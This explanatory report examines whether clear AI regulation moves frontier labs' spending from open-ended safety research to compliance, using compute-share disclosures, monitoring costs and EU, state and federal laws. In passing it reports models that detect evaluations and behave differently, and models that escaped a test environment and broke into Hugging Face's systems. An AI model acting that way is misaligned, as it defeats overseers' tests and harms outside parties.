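# Whether Regulatory Certainty Moves AI Lab Investment Toward or Away from Safety Research

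## What the question asks

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also employ people to make those systems safe, and governments have begun to legislate on AI safety. People disagree about how clear legal requirements affect the companies' safety work. A company that knows exactly what the law requires may invest more in safety research, or it may move people from research to compliance.

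Suppose an imaginary lab has a safety team of forty. Thirty of them study why AI systems sometimes pursue aims their makers never intended, and how to prevent it. The other ten test each new system before release. A new law then requires the lab to check whether each system can help someone make a biological weapon, using a test named in the law, and to send the result to a regulator before releasing the system. The head of the team might use the law to persuade the finance department to fund fifteen more testers, and keep all thirty researchers. Or the budget might stay the same, and fifteen of the thirty researchers would have to become testers.

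Staff who work on responsible AI in industry often cite current or upcoming regulation to get funding for their teams, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of studies. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teams (staff who attack their own company's AI systems to find faults), warns of "tunnel vision" where compliance drives the work, because teams look at the harms that regulators or managers already recognise and miss the rest. These findings are compatible, since a law can help a team get funding and also determine what the team looks at.

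A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the word "frontier" to general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so an unchanged system can drop out of the category when better ones appear. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them. Alignment research is the part that tries to make AI systems act as intended. It is open-ended when no regulator has specified the result in advance, and often the researchers could not specify it either. Compliance work aims at a compliance target, which is a defined result or document that a firm must produce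 to satisfy the law, and it includes showing that the firm has met the target. In the imaginary lab, the weapons test is compliance work and the thirty researchers do open-ended alignment research.

### Certainty and stringency

Regulatory certainty is how well a firm can predict what the law requires, how long the requirement will last and how the authorities will enforce it. A firm can be sure of one of these and unsure of another. In June 2007, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) task force reported on medicines that contain nanomaterials, which are extremely small engineered particles. The task force judged the agency's existing approach adequate, so companies knew that their products needed approval. The agency also promised more specific guidance, but Kwon, Youtie and colleagues (2022), in *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?*, put the wait for a first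 draft at about five years. During that time, companies did not know clearly what approval required.

American state laws on AI can have the opposite problem. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, describe a federal executive order that set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. A lab may therefore know what a state requires this year but not whether the requirement will still apply next year. Enforcement can also be uncertain. A lab may know that it must file a report by March but not whether anyone will read it or what will happen if the report is bad.

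Stewart (2010), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, instead distinguishes policy uncertainty from compliance uncertainty. Policy uncertainty is doubt about a regulation that may be coming. Compliance uncertainty is doubt about whether a product will pass under an existing regulation and how long the decision will take. A legislature can end policy uncertainty by passing the bill or dropping it, but compliance uncertainty lasts until the regulator issues guidance or builds up a record of decisions.

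Stringency, unlike certainty, is how much a requirement demands, whether or not the requirement is clear. The safety floor, the minimum level of safety that the law demands, can be low and clear, as in a rule that each lab publish one page a year about its safety work, or high and vague, as in a rule to "prevent catastrophic harm by all suitable means". Stewart illustrates why the difference matters. A drug company that is certain its trial will take ten years may invest less than one that wrongly expects five. Certainty reduces investment in that case because the company has become certain of a heavy burden.

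Most research on regulation and investment does not separate the effect of stricter requirements from the effect of greater certainty, because a new law usually brings both at once. Stewart notes that many studies use the cost of compliance to measure stringency, but also that doubt about whether a product will pass raises that cost. The measure therefore reflects both stringency and uncertainty. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah (2025) point out in *Regulation and Innovation*, a review for the UK's innovation agency, that the evidence also comes mostly from well-established sectors and tends to consider one type of regulation at a time.

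The effect of regulatory clarity is easier to isolate in medical devices. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports a study by the researcher Stern of nine devices for which the FDA had published formal guidance on what an application must contain and how the agency would evaluate it. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. Devices needed approval both before and after the guidance, so most of the change was probably in clarity. But faster approval does not necessarily mean a larger research budget, and the guidance may have changed how much evidence firms had to supply as well as how well they understood the request.

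### Rules and legal standards

Lawmakers choose how specific to make a law, and Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyses that choice in terms of cost. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides what a legal standard, such as a duty of reasonable care, requires when applying it to what someone did. (Legal standards are different from the technical standards that engineers write.) Schuett and colleagues, who call legal standards "principles", contrast a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. For AI, they contrast a rule that developers must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it with the principle that frontier systems "should be safe and secure".

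Rules and legal standards differ in who must work out what careful conduct requires. Under a rule, the lawmaker does this by studying the problem before drafting. Under a standard, the firm does it when it interprets the duty and decides how to act, and the court does it again when it judges what the firm did. Kaplow concludes that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are planning, their conduct is more likely to reflect the law than it is under a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

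Lawmakers write a rule once, whereas under a principle firms must work out what the law requires each time they act, so a rule saves the most effort where many people do the same thing often, as drivers do. There are few frontier labs, so rules would save less effort there. Policymakers may also lack the expertise to draft good rules for the labs, as Schuett and colleagues stress, and the labs are more likely to have it. They recommend starting mainly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as regulators learn. They add that anyone who rejects their assumptions, such as that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, might prefer more rules from the start.

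A lab under a duty of reasonable care has to find out what reasonable care means for a technology that nobody fully understands. It may fund research to do so, or it may just hire lawyers. A lab that has to reach a pass mark on a named test doesn't need to work this out, because the regulator has already decided what is required.

A rule can still leave a lab uncertain. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, and a rule can be so intricate that few people can tell what it requires. A rule can also have too little detail. The sample rule on dangerous capabilities leaves open which capabilities count and how good the evaluation must be. Schuett and colleagues observe that rules for emerging technologies need updating more often than principles do. A lab under a rule may therefore be more certain of what the law requires today but less certain that the requirement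 will last.

Lawmakers can also mix the two forms by adding a safe harbour, a provision that protects a firm from liability if it has met stated requirements. A law might keep the general duty of reasonable care but provide that a lab which has run certain listed tests will not be liable for breaching it. The duty stays vague, but labs now have a specific compliance target, and a cautious legal department will focus on meeting it.

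### How much money, and what it buys

Suppose the imaginary lab responds to its new law by enlarging the safety team from forty to fifty, with thirty people now on testing and twenty on alignment research. If everyone costs the same, total safety spending has risen by a quarter, even though alignment research has fallen by a third, from thirty people to twenty. A published total would show the increase but not the shift from alignment research to testing.

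Crowding out is a fall in one kind of work because resources move to another. Whether the law crowded out research therefore depends on what the lab would have spent and done without it. Suppose the lab had thirty researchers before the law and twenty after. Those numbers alone don't show the law's effect. If the lab had planned to keep all thirty, the law reduced its research staff by ten. If it had been about to cut them to twelve to release a product sooner, the law may have protected eight jobs.

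The safety share, meaning the part of a lab's research computing, staff or money that goes to safety research, can fall even when safety spending rises. If the imaginary lab's whole research staff grew from 400 to 1,000 while its safety team grew from 40 to 50, the share would halve from 10 percent to 5 percent. Real figures are scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports one estimate of about 6 percent of research computing, based on best-effort labels for a single week.

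Studies of innovation in general give good reason not to infer the mix of research from the total amount. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) found that regulation reduced only incremental innovation, and that firms that did innovate under regulation tended towards more radical work. By contrast, Vinals Musquera and Brennen report that some firms gave up radical new products for incremental ones after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. Neither finding concerns AI safety. Vinals Musquera and Brennen also caution that research and development spending may reflect compliance costs "rather than creativity", and a lab's safety budget presents the same difficulty.

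A shift towards compliance work is a change for the worse only if the lost research would have reduced danger by more than the new tests do. A test could be worth years of inconclusive research if it keeps a dangerous model off the market, but one that every model passes is worth very little. Much of the disagreement about clear rules is over which kind of test the regulator is likely to pick.

### Sorting the work

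Some tasks are easy to classify. Running a hazard test that the law requires, using a method it prescribes, is compliance work, even if the people running it are highly skilled. Inventing a new method for reading a model's internal states is open-ended research, because no regulator has specified what researchers should find. A model passes large arrays of numbers through many stages of calculation, and researchers try to work out from those numbers what the model is representing, such as whether it is treating a situation as a test.

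A published risk report is harder to classify as compliance or research. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to publishing such reports with some redactions and aims to have outside experts review them. The company also notes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", so the same report can be voluntary in one place and legally required in another. Where the law requires the report, writing it is compliance work. But if the writers find they can't support a claim they had meant to make, and the lab starts a study to test it, that study may well be open-ended research, even though a legal deadline prompted it.

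The hardest case to classify is a new evaluation method that a regulator later adopts. Devising the method was open-ended research, since nobody had fixed the result, but running it after adoption is compliance work. The lab may have had adoption in mind from the start. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which discusses Anthropic's policy, describes a hope that companies' voluntary practices would become a "floor" for regulation if the political will was there. Stern similarly suggests that medical device firms could work with the FDA early in development to help it write evaluation standards. Research can become law this way, but the process also gives a firm some say in how hard its own test will be.

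The label therefore depends on who set the result and when, not on the subject of the work or the job title of the person doing it. This makes the accounting difficult. Any law that dictated how labs divide their computing would need a workable way to distinguish serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* warns that labs do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

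### Why drugs, cars and banks

Laws aimed at frontier labs are recent, and there is little evidence of how labs respond to them. Drug makers, car makers and banks have faced definite requirements for decades, such as clinical trials, crash and emissions tests, and minimum capital levels, so researchers have had time to study how these companies invested under them.

The comparison is weakest on the hazard itself. Drug regulators know roughly how a poisonous drug harms a patient, and crash engineers know how a steering column injures a driver's chest. Schuett and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the risks of frontier AI are "poorly understood and rapidly evolving" and that many safety practices are still in their infancy. AI also has fewer agreed tests, and their results predict less. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an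 "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

Some models can also tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the press release for the same assessment, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Engineers programmed some cars, including Volkswagen diesels, to run cleaner during emissions tests, but a model can learn this kind of behaviour in training without anyone intending it. So a regulator who wants to specify a test for AI has to draw on unfinished evaluation research, and the people best placed to finish it mostly work at the labs that would have to pass the test.

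## What labs spend on safety research

Labs publish few figures showing what they spent on safety before a law took effect. Anthropic released one on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and how the lab divides its computing. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's explanation that it chose computing because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can count chips and read their logs, but would struggle to check what researchers spend their time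 thinking about.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research and development computing for safety research in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure. Within AI-led research, the safety share was about 12 percent.

The second number, 12 percent, is the share of AI-led research computing that went to safety, twice the share for Anthropic's research as a whole. The rest of the research must therefore have had a safety share below 6 percent. If AI-led research used a quarter of the research computing, the safety share of the other three quarters would be 4 percent. Some coverage misreported the 12 percent figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as AI-led research's share of all research computing,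 which would not measure safety work.

Anthropic regards its 6 percent as a conservative estimate because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, which could be a large amount. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless. Any way of dividing this stage's computing between safety and capabilities would be arbitrary, and Anthropic counts none of it as safety.

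The strict method makes more sense for a company that wants to help slow AI down than for one that wants to measure its safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, because companies under a limit would have reason to relabel their projects. They also treat work that needs little computing as negligible. Both choices suit a limit on capabilities research, but the second could undercount safety research. A theorist who works mostly on paper uses almost no computing and may still be doing some of the lab's most useful alignment research.

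Anthropic also left out the computing that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. Such a choice can substantially change a lab's reported safety share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical lab that puts 64 percent of its computing into capabilities research, 4 percent into other research and 4 percent into safeguard classifiers. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, it takes 4 percent of the lab's total computing and about 6 percent of its research computing. By adding the classifiers to both its safety and research totals, the lab could raise the latter share to about 11 percent, nearly double, without doing any more research.

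A single week also can't show a trend, and may not be typical. Suppose a lab's safety researchers use the same amount of computing every week, normally 6 percent of the research total. In a week when a large training run raises the total by half, their share falls to 4 percent.

Computing is also an imperfect measure of effort. As Anthropic pointed out, safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model. In the imaginary lab with forty safety staff among 400 researchers, safety has 10 percent of the people but might well have only 3 percent of the computing. This matters for the dispute over regulation because some compliance work needs a lot of computing. Running a weapons test on a large model thousands of times could take more computing than fifteen researchers used to study small models. If the law turned those fifteen into testers, the lab's safety share of computing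 might rise while its alignment research shrank.

Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes, and comparisons between labs would need common methods and independent checks. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It also expects the numbers to shift if labs coordinate to slow development. A later change in the 6 percent could come from such coordination, a new way of labelling projects or a law, and it would be impossible to tell which from the percentage alone.

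### Why monitoring is a separate cost

OpenAI published a larger number, about 20%, a month before Anthropic's disclosure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company built a new monitoring system for its riskiest work after two events. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a test of hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

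The new system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. Its effect on OpenAI's total computing is much smaller unless it covers everything. If it covered a quarter of the company's computing, it would add about 5 percent to the total. The 20 percent figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then to alignment research.

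Monitoring is mostly an operating cost. A monitor watches what a model does and blocks or flags actions that look dangerous. IT之家 reports figures for two of Anthropic's monitors. In August 2026, one checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before the agents acted, and blocked about one in 47,000. The other reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around fifty go to human reviewers.

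Blocking a dangerous action can prevent harm, but it doesn't explain why the model attempted the action or how to train a model that wouldn't. Monitoring costs also grow with the amount of work monitored, so a lab that doubled its training and monitored all of it would spend roughly twice as much on monitoring, even if it learned nothing new about safety. Designing a better monitor is research, and so is studying the fifty transcripts to find out what went wrong. OpenAI's 20 percent measures the cost of running the system, so comparing it with Anthropic's 6 percent doesn't show which company does more safety research.

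OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Unless other capabilities work took over the idle chips, safety research would have made up a larger share of OpenAI's research computing during those two weeks, even if safety researchers used no more computing than before. Such a pause may greatly reduce risk, but a larger safety share during the pause would not be evidence of more safety research.

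### An estimate in dollars

Anthropic's percentage can be converted to a rough dollar amount. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, and 6 percent of the research computing went to safety, safety research used about $300 million of computing that quarter.

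The one-half share for research is an assumption. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, research of all kinds takes 68 percent of the lab's computing, which would raise the estimate to about $410 million. A lab with more customers to serve might have only a quarter left for research. The safety share could also differ in other weeks or under another definition. The table shows the quarterly estimate, in millions of dollars, for several combinations of the two shares.

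| Part of computing that goes to research | Safety share of 3% | Safety share of 6% | Safety share of 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| 50% | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| 68% | 204 | 408 | 612 |

The highest figure is about eight times the lowest, and none of the assumptions behind either is far-fetched.

Differences in computing prices make the $300 million estimate more uncertain. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item on Anthropic's financial filing, puts the company's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, including $5 billion for short-term computing. Short-term computing costs much more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. If safety researchers mostly used the cheaper long-term capacity, the estimate is too high. It also leaves out salaries, which could be a larger share of spending on safety research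 than on training large models, because safety research needs less computing.

The $300 million would be a little under 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) takes from unaudited results. Over a year it would come to $1.2 billion, nearly three times the $433 million the company spent on all its computing in 2023. So if the estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic's spending on computing for safety has grown a great deal since 2023, whether safety's share has risen or fallen.

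Because lab budgets are growing so fast, dollar totals are a poor test of whether regulation affects safety spending. If a lab's computing budget quadruples in a year and the share it spends on safety stays constant, its safety spending will quadruple too, even without any regulation. The share is a better measure, though it depends on how safety research is defined, and unusual weeks can distort it.

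### Counting people and papers

Headcount includes researchers who rarely run large experiments, whom a measure of computing use would undercount. But a count by team would miss a move from research to compliance work, because the imaginary lab's fifteen new testers would still belong to the safety team. Job titles can also be ambiguous. An engineer who builds tools for both safety and capabilities researchers could be counted under either heading, or half under each.

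AI agents also make headcount harder to interpret. By Anthropic's measure, its AI model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate comes from a sample of about 15,000 tasks in the company's internal records, with Claude judging how much of each kind of task AI had done. This self-assessment deserves some caution, but even a much smaller rise would mean that thirty researchers could do more work in August than in February. If agents helped capabilities researchers more than they helped safety researchers, the balance of research would shift toward capabilities while headcount stayed the same.

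Outsiders can count publications without the labs' help. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, then used an AI model to classify each title as safety, capabilities or something else. The safety share of publications rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

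Finke's data are too weak to support the conclusion that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023. A reader pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which has many safety posts, and Finke accepted that a new version should include it. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main AI models, which makes its safety share look smaller. Finke also acknowledged that a blog post on a company's front page is not equivalent to a research paper in an index.

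The most damaging objection is that labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a lab finishes ten safety projects and ninety capabilities projects in a year, and publishes eight of the safety projects and twelve of the capabilities projects. Safety makes up 10 percent of its projects but 40 percent of its publications. If fiercer competition then leads the lab to publish only two capabilities projects, the safety share of publications rises to 80 percent, though the research hasn't changed. Finke had expected labs to publish successful capabilities results after a delay of perhaps six months, but a reader replied that frontier labs rarely share them at all.

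Secrecy of this kind can limit what even an assessor with special access can publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Safety results usually carry less of that commercial risk, so labs have less reason to withhold them.

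A law can also change publication counts directly, which makes them less useful for studying regulation. If a law requires labs to publish risk reports, the number of safety publications will go up even if the reports contain no new research.

### Figures from other labs

Other labs have disclosed some relevant figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) takes OpenAI's own figures for the electrical capacity of its data centres, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and converts this into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That gives a fair idea of OpenAI's total computing but not of how much goes to safety research. In November 2026 OpenAI also published a record of how well its models predict text after their first stage of training, going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan published Anthropic's in reply, remarking that labs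 rarely share such data. These records track capabilities, so they don't show the share that goes to safety research either.

At Google and Meta, even the total computing available to the AI lab is uncertain. Google owned the equivalent of roughly five million H100s at the end of 2025, but this computing also serves cloud customers and runs recommendation systems, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used slightly under half of it. A safety programme that used the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would therefore use 2 percent of Google's computing but a little over 4 percent of DeepMind's. Meta also uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements for its social networks.

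*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that public information on the automation of AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Public information on safety spending has much the same basis. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that labs regularly report how they divide their computing and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen think that strong audits could keep the error to about 6 percent, even at companies trying to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of all computing, the error could still be larger than the entire share that the lab in their example uses for safety research, which is at most 4 percent.

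## How definite the rules for AI labs are

The law now requires labs to disclose some of their safety work. Frontier labs have binding safety duties in the European Union and California. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Congress has been debating several federal bills. The laws are fairly definite about which documents a lab must produce, but much less definite about how good its safety tests must be. China has pass marks for how chatbots answer questions on forbidden topics, but none of these laws has one for dangerous capabilities. They also don't require open-ended alignment research or a minimum amount of safety spending.

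### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classifies as having "systemic risk". These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties are legal standards that don't specify which tests to run or what result counts as passing.

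In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice explaining how to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. CSET called the code's safety and security chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says the code turns the Act's general requirements into "concrete standards". That description fits the code's documentation requirements better than its testing requirements.

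The main document is a safety and security framework, in which a lab sets out how it will find, measure and limit serious risks. METR's template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), has headings for identifying risks, sorting them into tiers, deciding which are acceptable and estimating when future models will reach a higher tier. A manager could readily assign these headings to staff, but knowing what to write under them is harder. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Act, and does not consider it state of the art.

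The chapter names kinds of evaluation but leaves the choice of test to the lab. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says signatories commit to methods such as benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The lab must decide who takes part, what task they attempt and how large an improvement is alarming. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another model with acceptable risks.

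Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) recognise that appropriate measures will often require them "to adopt at least the state of the art". They can use a "less advanced process, measure, methodology, method, or technique" if it can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a lab whose model fails basic biology questions could probably skip a months-long uplift study. The Code also allows alternative methods, and a lab that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently counts as advancing the state of the art.

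The state of the art changes, so a lab can't be sure what the code will require in two years. Suppose a lab uses written exam questions to check whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. A rival then publishes a better method, in which novices attempt practice laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. The first lab may have to adopt this more expensive method. This gives labs a reason to follow research on evaluation, but it doesn't force them to do their own, because they can wait and copy what others publish.

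The code's legal status adds some uncertainty. Developers can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting describe the code as "a way of complying", so a lab that doesn't sign can try to show compliance by other means. But following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it is weaker than a full safe harbour. It is also meant to be temporary. Under the Act, labs can rely on the code until formal European technical standards are ready, and a lab that has built its procedures around it may then have to change them.

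Enforcement began a year after the duties did. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

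Labs don't yet know how the Commission will use these powers. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by AI agents during testing, including the one at Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. Their reading would leave some of a lab's riskiest work outside the law, but if it is wrong, labs have duties during their own experiments that they may not have planned for.

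### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write and publish their own risk frameworks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Each developer chooses the tests, the level of danger that calls for extra safeguards, and the safeguards themselves.

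*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains why a legislature might leave so much to the companies. AI changes so fast that early rules could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, the companies, which have much of the expertise, design the safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The resulting evidence is supposed to help lawmakers write better rules later.

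A company must follow its framework once the framework is published. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so the company has in effect written part of its own law. This can make the requirement very certain, as when a lab promises to run three named tests before every release.

A lab could instead promise to investigate any sign that a model is hiding its aims until researchers can explain it. That would commit the lab to open-ended research, and it might be unable to keep the promise, because nobody knows how long an explanation will take or whether researchers will find one. A cautious lawyer would delete the promise or replace it with something the lab is sure it can finish, such as a written review within thirty days. SB 53 allows ambitious promises, but it makes them legally riskier than modest ones.

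The size of the penalty also matters. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A lab may care more about the embarrassment of a public case or how a violation would look to other regulators than about the fine.

Parts of SB 53 are also unsettled. Singer and colleagues list choices California faces in implementing the law, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. A two-hundred-page framework needs far more staff than a two-page one.

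New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, and Illinois passed its bill shortly before the first of this year's House drafts, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A lab can probably write one framework and adapt it for each state. But California gives a lab 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and New York gives it 72 hours, so a lab under both laws needs staff who can meet the shorter deadline. The larger uncertainty is whether Congress will override the state laws, as it may.

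### The federal bills

Federal law has no equivalent of SB 53. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk frameworks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would also be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion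 in property damage. Even with these thresholds, a lab would have to judge whether the risk from a particular model was foreseeable and material.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though not laws on their use. A document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the plan, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal requirements. A lab would have one set of development rules instead of several, but it would know that states could regulate development again in the fourth year.

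In July the sponsors rewrote part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to their announcement on Capitol Releases, they had narrowed the override of state law and sharpened the rules on audits and reporting after seven weeks of comments. The bill's duties increase with the developer's size and include model cards (short public descriptions), risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

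The rules in the July bill were clear, but they had changed since the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the time allowed for reporting an incident had dropped from 15 days to 72 hours. The bill also has four definitions of a critical safety incident, three of which don't require any harm. Under the June draft, a lab could have decided what to report at its normal management meetings, but under the July bill it would need people ready to make that decision over a weekend.

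The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's activities when a catastrophic risk is imminent. For a lab about to release a major model, such an order could cost far more than the fine.

Senate negotiators worked on a vaguer and possibly tougher plan. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The plan would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

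The commerce secretary could ask a lab to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters story, but nobody has said what evidence would be enough. As of September, the negotiators also hadn't agreed on who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. That would take some testing decisions away from the AI labs and might also reduce their work.

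The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

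Democrats won the elections and will control Congress from January. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. The next day, Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Any bill they pass will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, which Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects to favour lighter regulation. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

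### The Federal Trade Commission

Labs already face a much older and vaguer federal consumer protection law, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

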